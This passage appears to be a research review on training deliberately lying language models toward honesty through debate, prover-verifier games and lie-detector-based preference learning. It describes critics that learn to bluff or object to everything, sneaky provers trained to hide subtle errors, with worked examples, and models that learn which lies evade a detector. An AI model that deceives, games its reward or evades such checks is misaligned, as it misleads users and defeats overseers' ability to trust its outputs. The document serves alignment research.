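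The programs also never penalised a justified objection, though a real judge may. If a judge did so with probability *g*, disagreeing with a lie would earn 1 − *g* and agreeing would earn 1 − *c*. Training would then teach the critic to accept lies whenever *g* exceeded *c*. Brown and colleagues measured how slowly a weak judge repairs a critic, but a judge that the liar can persuade might make the critic worse.

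The experiment also suggests that good criticism doesn't transfer fully between subjects. Every judge always penalised the critic for accepting lies about other subjects. If that lesson had carried over completely to health, the value of *c* would hardly have mattered.

In the liar experiment, such a blind spot would slow the proposer's recovery on the same subject. In the idealised natural-gradient model, a liar that starts out honest 1% of the time takes ln(99)/*b* units of time to become honest half the time, where *b* is the fraction of lies the critic detects. This assumes that the critic never objects to true answers and that the judge always sides with the critic. Recovery takes about 5 units if the critic detects 90% of lies, 8 if it detects 56% and 57 if it detects 8%.

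A critic might also ignore lies on purpose, especially if it shares the proposer's weights. Brown and colleagues instructed both debaters in a self-play experiment to underperform on health questions, and performance on those questions recovered more slowly in longer debates. They first suspected that the debaters were colluding and that each extra turn gave them another chance to settle on the same wrong answer. In the transcripts, however, the debaters agreed less often on health questions than on others, which ruled this out.

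### A critic that objects to everything

The opposite failure appeared in a self-play experiment on competition mathematics, with a set-up similar to Brown and colleagues'. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct as both proposer and critic, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the longer of two formats, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied, and the critic gave a final response.

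The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training and stayed between the results of training with the judge but no critic and training with an answer key. But after about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language, whether or not it had found an error. It also learned to call a solution correct in its first speech and then attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

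These results come from one training run per format and judge, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for training without a critic. But the critic behaved as you would expect from its reward, and the critic that DeepMind instructed to mislead learned to behave in much the same way.

The proposer could still improve because training compared each of its solutions only with its other solutions to the same problem. If true answers won only 30% of debates against a harsh critic and false ones won 5%, true answers would still have a 25-point advantage. Learning would stall only if the critic won nearly every debate, as it did at DeepMind before the word limits.

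This is less reassuring when the proposer has been fine-tuned to lie. The mathematics proposer was an ordinary model, which presumably gave many correct solutions from the start. If nearly all of a proposer's answers are false, a harsh critic mostly affects which lies do best. Its attacks would favour lies that hold up against emphatic language, and those needn't be any closer to the truth.

Speaking last is an advantage in its own right. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses a simplified game in which two debaters take turns to reveal facts, one trying to raise the judge's final estimate and the other trying to lower it. If φ(*x*, *y*) is the estimate after the first debater reveals *x* and the second reveals *y*, then

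max_x min_y φ(*x*, *y*) ≤ min_y max_x φ(*x*, *y*).

The debater who wants a high estimate goes first on the left and second on the right. It never does worse by going second, because it can adapt its choice to what its opponent has already revealed. This is true whether the debater is honest or dishonest, so having the last word helps an honest critic expose lies but also helps a dishonest critic discredit true answers.

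The paper on the mathematics experiment suggests two changes to the rules, neither of which had been tested. Both debaters could write their final statements at the same time, or the critic could be penalised heavily if the proposer showed that an objection was baseless. The second change relies on the judge to recognise a baseless objection, which the judge in the experiment was bad at.

### A judge that copies the critic

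Even an honest critic is of limited use if the judge can't tell good objections from bad ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested several pairs of models in which a stronger model debated before a weaker judge. A proposer solved a problem, a critic was free to agree or disagree with the solution, and the judge decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer explained its solution with no critic present. The researchers didn't train any of the models.

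They later added mathematics problems and reported the results in a post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). In a reply to a comment there, they give the change in balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones. If balanced accuracy is B, the advantage of the truth is 2B − 1, so the critic added twice the change in B to that advantage.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in the truth's advantage | Statistically significant |
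|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +28 points | Yes |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +26 points | Yes |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +29 points | Yes |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +2 points | No |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −1 point | No |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +13 points | Yes |
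| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +12 points | Yes |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +5 points | No |

In the original five pairings, on programming and logic, a critic helped only when it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the study can't show how much each one matters. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts on programs, but with one it did so in only 16% to 31% and started summarising the critic's opinion instead.

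Some of debate's gains in mathematics come from comparing it with a weak baseline. The proposer's explanation can mislead a judge who reads it without a critic's reply. The gpt-oss judge did about as well when it read only the solution as it did after a full debate, so the critic may have done little more than cancel out the harm from the proposer's explanation.

Even the judges that benefited relied heavily on the critic. On programming problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must reflect problem difficulty, since critics make mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepted the critic's verdict without checking it, despite being prompted to check for itself. The judge and the critic also came from the same model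 family, so they may have shared blind spots.

One commenter objected that this study isn't really debate, because the critic had no reason to attack a correct solution. That is fair if the aim is to test adversarial debate, but the liar experiment needs this kind of critic, one that says what it believes. The more important difference between the two is that the study's proposers were trying to be right, so the study doesn't show whether a judge would follow an honest critic against a skilled liar.

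A judge that follows the critic is useful only while the critic is honest. Once training rewards the critic for winning, the critic can exploit the judge's trust. This may be why Kenton and colleagues suggest that how quickly a judge's verdicts deteriorate matters more than their initial accuracy, although a less accurate judge also slows training.

### Fixed and trained critics

Keeping the critic fixed would stop it from learning to bluff, but the critic could fall behind as the proposer improves. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, compared fixed and trained critics in 2026 using a substitute for training that needed less compute. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every combination. The researchers simulated training the proposer by drawing several solutions at random and keeping the one the judge rated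 highest. With ten draws, the top-rated solution has a 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or 18%, chance of selection, compared with 2% for a single draw. They simulated training the critic in the same way, keeping the most damaging critique.

With no critic, stronger selection on programming problems raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding an ordinary critic, without selecting among its critiques, removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference to the proposer's accuracy on programming problems, logic puzzles or formal proofs. The prompt forbade the critic to concede, so it objected to both correct and incorrect solutions. Its critiques must have helped because the judge could tell stronger objections from weaker ones.

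One explanation, offered in a follow-up comment on the post, is that the judge's rating of a solution varies with the critique it reads, so averaging over many ordinary critiques makes the rating more reliable. Averaging had a large effect, while choosing the harshest critique had little effect except on programming problems where the proposer could reply. If the same is true in real training, an experimenter could improve an honest critic by sampling it several times per answer, without rewarding it for winning.

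One published example shows the risk of rewarding critiques for lowering the judge's estimate. The problem was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer's program used a wrong formula that had been checked against only one case. After a weak critique, the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic tested a centre point with two neighbours and claimed that the true average was 4 steps, where the program gave 6. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct average is 5, because reaching the first neighbour takes one step and reaching the second takes four more on average. The post presents this critique as a successful counterexample. The program was wrong, but the judge accepted a false calculation, and a reward for winning would have reinforced it.

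Arcadia's result conflicts with the preliminary runs at DeepMind, where a fixed critic was no better than no critic. The difference may come from how much pressure the critic faced. Reinforcement learning, unlike choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions to one problem, can teach a proposer a trick that works on every problem, and a fixed critic never learns to answer it. The Arcadia researchers acknowledge that a stronger critic might help only once the proposer has learned to exploit the ordinary one. Their main analysis also used only 28 problems.

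Other work favours training the critic. In *RLAC*, Wu et al. (2026) trained a generator and a critic together on factual writing and programming, and found that a critic that kept learning worked better than a fixed one. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains a critic alongside an agent so that its advice stays relevant as the agent improves, and rewards the critic when the agent does better after taking the advice. Neither result shows that a critic stays honest when its reward depends on persuading a judge.

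A critic for the liar experiment probably has to keep learning, because enough training will push the liar toward whatever a fixed critic misses. The Arcadia result suggests that a fixed critic may be good enough at first, so an experimenter could start with one and retrain it when its detection rate falls.

### Paying the critic for accuracy

A trained critic's honesty depends mostly on its reward, and a reward of 1 − *r* encourages bluffing. Elasky and colleagues plan to test a different rule. When the debaters disagree, the winner gets a reward and the loser gets a penalty. When they agree, both get nothing if they are right and a penalty if they are wrong.

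Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. A critic that objects to a true answer and fools the judge with probability *e* earns *e* − (1 − *e*), or 2*e* − 1, on average. Agreeing earns 0, so the critic does better by objecting only if it fools the judge more than half the time.

The same rule weakens the proposer's incentive to be honest, much as letting both debaters state the same answer does. A true answer that an honest critic accepts earns 0, while a lie that wins with probability *w* earns 2*w* − 1 on average, which is more than 0 whenever *w* is above one half.

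An experimenter can avoid this by rewarding the two debaters separately. The proposer's reward can still depend on the judge, while the critic's depends only on whether its own assessment matches an answer key. *MADA-RL* (2026) uses a reward of this kind in a system where several generators answer a question before a critic gives its own answer. The critic's training signal includes twice the difference between its own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the generators' average accuracy. This term is highest when the critic is right and the generators are all wrong, and lowest when the critic is wrong and they are all right. If a quarter of the generators are right, for example, the critic scores 1.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. If all of them are right, it scores 0 for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one.

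This kind of reward trains the critic to recognise the truth but not to explain it, and DeepMind's tests with an answer key showed that explaining is harder to train. Researchers could show the judge the critic's past accuracy, which would give the judge a reason to trust an unexplained objection. But the judge would then be relying indirectly on the answer key, and the experiment would be a weaker test of debate.

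A critic trained with an answer key also has to stay honest on questions without one, and the health experiment suggests that honesty won't automatically carry over even from one school subject to another. At a minimum, the critic's training should include both true and false answers in every subject the liar will debate, and the experimenter should measure *a* and *b* separately for each subject. An average over all subjects could look excellent even if the critic accepts nearly every lie about medicine.

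## Prover–verifier training and the prover paid to deceive

Prover–verifier games replace the critic and the fixed judge with a verifier that learns from an answer key. They also deliberately train a liar, called the sneaky prover. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version at OpenAI, described in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They wanted a strong model to write solutions that a weaker model, and eventually a person, could check. They used the sneaky prover mainly to give the verifier difficult examples.

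### One round of the game

The problems are grade-school mathematics questions with known answers. Both models come from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its original training. The two models never train on the same problem. Each round has four steps:

1. The researchers collect solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
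2. They train the verifier on these labelled solutions to score right ones above wrong ones.
3. They train the prover by reinforcement learning against this verifier, which now stays fixed. The prompt puts the prover in the helpful or the sneaky role with equal probability. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
4. They add the new solutions to the collection and start again with fresh copies of both models.

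The verifier gives each solution a score *v* from 0 to 1. Perfect completeness requires the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly and every one of its solutions to score 1. Perfect soundness requires every wrong solution to score 0, whichever prover of the same kind wrote it. Real models can only come close to either.

### Why the sneaky role can't teach honesty

Let *q* be 1 if a solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. Right solutions fit the helpful role and wrong ones fit the sneaky role. In the theory, the reward *r*(*v*, *q*) must meet two conditions:

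r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all v₁ and v₂,

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

Under the first, any solution that fits the role earns more than any that doesn't, and under the second, the more convincing of two solutions that fit the role earns more.

A sneaky prover earns r(1, 0) for a right solution that fully convinces the verifier and r(0, 1) for a wrong one that the verifier rejects outright. The first condition makes r(0, 1) larger, so even a failed lie earns more than a right solution the verifier fully believes. Among wrong solutions, the second condition gives more reward to the more convincing ones, so the training is intended to make the prover better at lying.

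Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if the provers can produce any solution, completeness and soundness hold exactly when the game is at a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. Even at this equilibrium, where the game works perfectly, the sneaky prover keeps lying, although the verifier rejects every lie.

The reward that worked best in practice departs from the first condition. It compares each solution's score with the average for the same problem and role. A solution at or below the average gets −1, whether or not it fits the role. A solution that beats the average by *V* gets +*V* if it fits the role and −*V* if it doesn't. The researchers also tried a stricter reward, which gives a solution the verifier's score if it fits the role and −2 if it doesn't. The table applies both rewards to four invented scores that average zero.

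| Solution | Score | Sneaky role, strict reward | Sneaky role, main reward | Helpful role, main reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but convincing | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Right and convincing | +0.4 | −2 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| Right but unconvincing | −0.7 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Under the main reward, a sneaky prover that hasn't yet found a convincing wrong solution can be penalized less for a correct solution than for an unconvincing wrong one. But a correct solution never earns it a positive reward, so a convincing wrong solution still earns the most.

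Training worked less well with the strict reward. The sneaky prover soon gave wrong answers, but its solutions became convincing only slowly. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles settled into different styles, so the verifier could recognise the sneaky prover without checking any mathematics. With the strict reward, a very small model could tell throughout training which role had written a solution. With the main reward, it could do so almost perfectly at the end of the first round but hardly at all by the last. In the liar experiment, a judge that had learned to reject the liar's style might also reject its first true answers.

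### Subtler lies and clearer solutions

The sneaky prover's errors became harder to spot from round to round. In one early solution, it adds 45 and 90 to get 110 and converts three hours into 150 minutes. In a solution from round 3, it works out what two flatmates each owe for paint. It correctly adds up 1,150 square feet of wall, but then divides by 400 square feet per gallon and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. When GPT-4 rated small portions of the sneaky solutions, the worst portion of each still scored very low, but the average score rose over the rounds.

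In their main study, Kirchner and colleagues also gave 75 people at most 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. The participants became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds progressed. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the starting model's and were right more often.

People's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a ten-person pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. Participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. If the decline wasn't real, fatigue is the likelier cause, because practice should have made participants more accurate.

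In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), training for clearer solutions improved accuracy half as much as rewarding right answers alone. The helpful prover's accuracy also dropped towards the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues think this may be because it shared weights with the sneaky prover. If so, training the model to lie in one role made it less truthful in the other.

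### Lying to a verifier that learns

Within the shared model, the sneaky prover needed more training in each round to find convincing lies. This could mean the verifier had improved, or that the helpful role was holding the sneaky one back. To find out which, Kirchner and colleagues trained sneaky-only provers with their own weights. In most of these tests, an attack counted as successful when 95% of the prover's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones.

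These provers also needed more steps to fool later verifiers. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4.

If a fixed debate judge accepts a lie as true, training keeps making that lie more common. In the prover–verifier game, the same lie becomes a labelled example for training the next verifier, so it may work for only one round.

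In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on a single liar. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to replace a correct step in a mathematical solution with a wrong one, and another copy to act as critic. An altered step counted as wrong only if a third model solved the problem at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. After a round of reinforcement learning, the liar fooled the original critic 32.5% of the time and the retrained critic only 13.2% of the time.

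Retraining also made the critic reject more correct steps. On a set of steps labelled by people, it detected 86.1% of the wrong ones, up from 74.2%, but rejected 40.6% of the correct ones, up from 32.2%. For a judge that always followed the critic, the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong steps would have grown only from 42 to 45.5 percentage points. A second round of retraining raised it to 51.7 points, mostly because the critic rejected fewer correct steps.

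The second round worked only when the liar still had a fair chance of fooling the critic. When Chen and colleagues generated the new examples by pitting the liar against the retrained critic, which it rarely fooled, the critic's accuracy on another test fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. When they used the original critic instead, the newly trained critic reached 77.7%. A critic that already catches nearly every lie may therefore gain little from more training against the same liar.

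Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version in which the prover has no assigned role and its only reward is the verifier's score. This is close to a free-choice debate without a critic. The prover started as an ordinary model that was fairly good at these problems, but in the early rounds training against the verifier drove its accuracy below 20%. The drop generally took longer in later rounds, and some verifiers became so robust that 8,000 steps weren't enough to cause it. Whether rewarding the prover for being convincing favoured the truth therefore depended on how well the verifier had been trained.

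None of OpenAI's provers trained for more than one round, because each round started from fresh weights. The increasingly subtle flaws came from a series of new deceptive provers trained against stricter verifiers. The results don't show whether a deceptive prover that kept failing to convince the verifier would eventually start giving correct answers.

### A liar that has the right answer

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, from February 2026, tries to avoid the loss of accuracy. It compares about 60% accuracy for OpenAI's helpful prover with 80% for a model trained only to be right. Its game first trains a solver only to be right. A translator, which plays both the faithful and the sneaky role, then rewrites the solver's work for a small verifier to check. The faithful translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of test problems and was right on 56.9%, against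 57.0% for the solver. The researchers' own version of the original game reached only 22.3%, though they suggest that having no room to reason before writing may also have lowered its accuracy. They didn't test either game on people.

OpenAI's sneaky prover didn't receive the true answer, and it earned the same reward for a deliberate error as for an honest mistake. The sneaky translator has the true answer in its prompt, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation when it gives a false one.

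In one published problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, for a total of 168. Before training, the sneaky translator reached 168, added another 42 to get 210, and wrote that the verifier would be absolutely convinced. After eight rounds of training, it stopped at today's 126 books and gave that as the total. The faithful translator's solution from the same round also doesn't show the final addition, going straight from 126 to 168. The two arguments are almost the same apart from the final number, so a verifier has to do the addition itself to tell which is right.

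The faithful role doesn't teach honesty either, because the translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. In the theoretical version of the game, the translator is then rewarded for persuading the verifier of that wrong answer, although the reward used in practice penalises this. Moving a sneaky translator into the faithful role would mostly test whether it can copy an answer from its prompt.

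### Prover–estimator debate in practice

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* left open how to apply its theory to training real language models. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, a symposium paper from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, tried to do so with questions about long texts. The estimator gives each of the prover's smaller claims a probability, and the prover then picks the claim whose probability it rates as most wrong and breaks that claim down in turn. A stronger language model checks the last claim several times, and the majority verdict decides whether it counts as true.

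The two players had separate weights, but both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. The estimator was trained to reduce the squared difference between its probabilities and the truth, and the prover was trained with GRPO and a KL penalty. Guan and Hou report that each of the theory's main assumptions failed.

| Assumption | Observation |
|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are accurate | They varied widely and didn't consistently improve |
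| The smaller claims support the original claim | They drifted away from it |
| The prover finds the best reply to the estimator | Its reward stayed negative or near zero, and its behaviour hardly changed |
| The final check is reliable | The resulting reward was noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

Guan and Hou conclude that training may fail to reach an equilibrium even when the rules of the game favour it. That is a reasonable warning, and the theory of slow convergence supports it. They also argue that the failures are structural and not merely due to small models, but their evidence for this is thin. The prover was updated once every five iterations in a run of at most 100, so it was updated at most 20 times. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, but the largest ran for only 120 iterations. They themselves list model size and shallow debates as limitations,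 and say that their results don't refute the theory.

A prover that barely changed during training can't show what the reward would eventually teach a liar.

### Switching a sneaky prover to the helpful reward

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that takes a prover trained only to be sneaky and starts rewarding it for being helpful. OpenAI's game and the decoupled game both restart from the original weights in every round, so a trained liar is never rewarded for being helpful. Chen and colleagues rewarded their liar only for lying, and Guan and Hou started from an ordinary model.

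The experimenter would first train a sneaky-only prover until about 95% of its answers were wrong and the verifier often believed them. The experimenter would then need to confirm, by questioning the prover directly, that it could still solve the problems. Next, the experimenter would switch to the helpful reward without resetting the weights. As a control, the experimenter would train an untouched copy of the starting model with the same helpful reward, verifier, problems and number of steps.

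Both stages should use the same neutral prompt, so that the removal of a sneaky instruction can't explain a recovery.

A prover that is right 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, chance of producing at least one right solution in a group of eight. That should be enough for training to work, but 5% may be close to the level from which a prover cannot recover. In three of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs, the share of honest verdicts fell to between 4% and 15% before it began to recover. In the runs that seemed to have collapsed permanently, at most 3% of verdicts were honest, though those runs also gave honesty a smaller relative reward.

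The main helpful reward could delay recovery. A slightly convincing lie with a relative score of +0.2 earns −0.2, while a true solution that scores below average earns −1. A former sneaky prover has only practiced making lies convincing, so its early attempts at the truth may often earn less than its lies. The strict reward avoids this problem because every right solution earns more than every wrong one.

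Both helpful rewards use the answer key, so these runs can test whether a lying model recovers when telling the truth is rewarded, but not whether the game itself rewards telling the truth. A second pair of runs should therefore reward the prover only with the verifier's score, which is closer to a debater's reward.

Each of the three outcomes would look different beside the control run:

- **The prover becomes honest.** Its accuracy on new problems rises to the level of the control run, and its remaining wrong solutions convince the verifier no more often than the control's do. Any delay in catching up measures how much the dishonest start mattered.
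- **It becomes a better liar.** Many of its answers are still wrong, and the verifier accepts a larger share of those than before the switch. A second verifier, not used in training, accepts more of them too. This is a serious possibility when the verifier's score is the only reward, but would be surprising under a helpful reward.
- **It stays as it was.** Its accuracy remains near 5% while the control improves, and its lies are no more convincing than before. The experimenter should then check whether training changed the model at all and how often it sampled a right answer.

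The result could also be mixed, with the switched prover matching the control's accuracy but the verifier accepting far more of its wrong solutions than of the control's. The prover would then have stopped choosing false answers but kept its skill at making them look right, which would make its unintentional mistakes more dangerous.

Some evidence suggests that a sneaky prover would still distinguish true claims from false ones internally, and could draw on this if it returned to honesty. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to their model's internal activations to separate claims that follow from the given facts from claims that don't. In ten models that later collapsed into bluffing, the classifier still ranked a claim that follows above one that doesn't in 92% to 99% of comparisons. However, the scores had shifted so far that the classifier's original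 cut-off labelled most of the false claims as true. The original cut-off still worked in models that ended up honest, including those that had bluffed for a while.

The switch should take little work to test, because the code for the decoupled game experiments is public and includes a version of OpenAI's game in which the prover chooses its own answer. But the helpful prover gets only 22.3% of problems right, so even full recovery would be hard to distinguish from a small improvement. An experimenter would need a stronger starting model.

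## Training that punishes lies without an opponent

A developer can also punish lies without a debate, by using an automatic lie detector or by checking a model's statements against known facts. Most of these experiments start from ordinary chat models, so they can't replace the liar experiment. But they vary the strength of the pressure against lying more systematically than the debate studies. Their results show when that pressure makes a model honest and when it only makes the lies harder to detect.

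### A lie detector behind the labels

The most detailed evidence comes from *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025). Its dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with background information for an AI assistant, a user's question, and two replies, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, the assistant runs inside an app that has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a software fault, and a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. A reply counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the background information, so the assistant is unlikely to have given it out of ignorance.

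The experiment models a developer with two kinds of rater. Cheap raters can't recognise lies and prefer the deceptive reply, while expensive raters recognise lies and prefer the truth. In a talk about the work, *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy (2025) estimates that checking one long programming transcript for deception could cost thousands of dollars. The developer therefore uses a lie detector to choose which replies the expensive raters see. Cundy and Gleave simulated the raters with a fixed rule.

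| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truthful reply | 1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

They turned these rewards into preferences between the two replies. If the truthful reply has reward R_T and the deceptive one R_D, the simulated rater prefers the truthful one with probability

P = exp(R_T) / (exp(R_T) + exp(R_D)).

The rater therefore prefers a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time. The formula gives 12% for a caught lie, although the paper states 5%.

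The detector is a simple classifier that reads the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as that model processes a reply. The researchers trained it on 5% of the examples and varied its threshold to change how many lies it caught. They then trained copies of the same Llama model on the resulting preferences, using either DPO or GRPO. For GRPO, they first trained a reward model to predict the preferences. The detector influenced only the labels and took no part in the reinforcement learning.

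In tests of the trained models, the detector still read the original model's activations, so a trained model could get a lie past it only by changing the text of its reply. This makes the detector somewhat like a debate judge, who also has only the text to go on.

### The share of lies caught

Before any of this training, the Llama model gave deceptive replies 22% of the time, often in examples where the background information described someone forcing the assistant to lie. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on the same 100 prompts.

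| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the shift from honesty to deception was abrupt as detectors caught fewer lies. When the detector caught less than roughly 70% of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's replies were deceptive, and nearly all of these got past the detector used in labelling. When the detector caught more than 90%, models with one, three and eight billion parameters all became mostly honest.

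The average reward for lying doesn't explain where this change happened. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a model that lies without knowing which lies will pass earns

−1 × *t* + 2 × (1 − *t*) = 2 − 3*t*

on average, against 1 for the truth. Lying is then worthwhile only if *t* is below one third. At 57%, such a model would earn just 0.29 by lying, yet the trained model lied in 93% of its replies. It must have learned which kinds of lie the detector missed.

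In debate, the counterpart of *t* is the probability that the critic exposes a lie, assuming the judge then rejects it. An experimenter can measure this before training by having the critic assess the liar model's existing arguments. But Cundy and Gleave's result suggests that this measurement will overstate the pressure towards honesty during training, because training favours lies the critic misses. A fixed critic that catches 57% of the liar's lies at first may catch hardly any later in training.

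The 70% threshold shouldn't carry over to debate, because it depends on the rewards. In this experiment, a missed lie earned twice the reward of telling the truth. The equivalent in a debate would be a judge who finds the false answer more convincing than the true one unless the critic exposes it. If the judge already leans towards vitamin C as the answer to the scurvy question, a critic with a much lower detection rate could be enough.

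The concealment was also incomplete. Many of the deceptive replies that passed the detector still scored as more suspicious than truthful ones, so a stricter threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. Debate judges who give probabilities might show a similar pattern, choosing false answers with less confidence than true ones.

False alarms may also encourage deception. In a cheaper version of the scheme, the researchers penalised every reply that the detector flagged, including truthful ones. Training still produced mostly honest models when the detector caught 80% to 90% of lies, but deception rose again above 90%, where the detector also flagged many truthful replies. Truthful replies still received much higher rewards than lies on average, so Cundy and Gleave suggest that the extra false alarms taught the reward model more about how the detector worked. These preliminary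 results suggest another way in which a critic that objects to nearly everything could help a liar, by showing which kinds of wording draw objections.

Despite these problems, choosing which replies to check with a detector can make better use of expensive checks than choosing them at random. Suppose one reply in ten is a lie, and a detector catches 80% of lies while flagging 5% of truthful replies. Training and using the detector would require expensive checks on about 15% of all replies, and lies would earn an average reward of about −0.4. If the developer checked the same number of replies at random, lies would earn about 1.5 on average, more than the truth. In debate, a critic can focus checks in a similar way by directing the judge to the step most likely to be wrong.

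### Exploration by honest models and liars

The second factor Cundy and Gleave identify is how much a model explores during training. In their GRPO runs, the model wrote eight replies to each question. If the reward model scored a lie among them as acceptable, training could reinforce and refine it. DPO only compares two replies already in the dataset, so it never scores new lies from the model.

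With DPO, the deception rate stayed below 25% for realistic detectors and changed gradually. The models seem to have learned roughly how often the labels favoured lies, but not which lies the detector would miss. For a detector that catches 82% of lies, copying that frequency would give a deception rate of 17% or 23%, depending on whether the labels favoured a caught lie 5% or 12% of the time, and the trained model's rate was 15%.

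GRPO was more likely to produce a deceptive model when it had better information about the reward. When the researchers gave the reward model exact rewards instead of noisy preferences, the switch to deception happened at a detection rate of about 75%, compared with about 60% in the matching runs with noisy preferences. Debate training resembles the GRPO runs, but its feedback may be even more informative because the judge scores each of the debater's own arguments without a reward model in between.

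Cundy and Gleave recommend training methods with little exploration. This makes sense for a model that starts out honest, because exploration lets it discover lies that earn reward. A model fine-tuned to lie already lies, so it needs exploration to find truthful answers.

Their honest results may therefore depend on starting with an honest model. A missed lie always received the highest reward, but the honest models never reached that behaviour. Suppose a detector misses 5% of lies at random. If a model lies in a tenth of its replies, about 4% of its groups of eight replies contain a lie that would be rewarded more than the truth. If it lies every time, the figure is 34%. The reward model doesn't recognise all of these missed lies, but a lying model would still produce lies that are rewarded more than the truth much more often.

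Another reason DPO might help a liar is that each pair in DolusChat includes a truthful reply, so training can reinforce the truth even if the model would never have written it. A debate experimenter could borrow this idea by having the liar write one case for each of the four vitamins in the scurvy question. The judge would score all four after hearing the critic, and the experimenter would then delete the instructions that assigned the answers and train on the comparisons. These would always include a case for vitamin C, even if the experimenter didn't know it was correct. The judge would still have to prefer the true case, and nobody appears to have tried this with a liar model.

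### Staying close to an honest model

The third factor is the KL penalty, which in this experiment kept the model close to a mostly honest starting point. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of replies, while a strong enough penalty brought the deception rate close to zero. The strength of the penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

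With the weaker detector, some of the honesty that seemed to come from punishing lies came from the starting model. In the liar experiment, the same penalty for moving away from the starting model would preserve the lying. Even when the starting model is honest, Cundy and Gleave doubt that strong penalties of this kind are practical for the most capable systems, because developers now train reasoning models with ever weaker penalties.

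They also used only one dataset, and they trained and tested the detector and the models on similar examples. A debate critic may encounter unfamiliar subjects and styles of argument.

### A reward for leaving the listener better informed

A detector is unnecessary if the trainer knows the facts and can measure whether a conversation misled someone. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, call their measure belief misalignment. One language model plays a speaker with private information, such as a seller trying to persuade a buyer to view a house. Another estimates what the listener believes about each relevant fact before and after the conversation. For facts *i* = 1 to *k*, let φᵢ be 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false, and let bᵢ be the listener's belief in it. If the speaker takes *n* turns, the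 measure is

M = (1/n) × (Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢ(end)| − Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢ(start)|).

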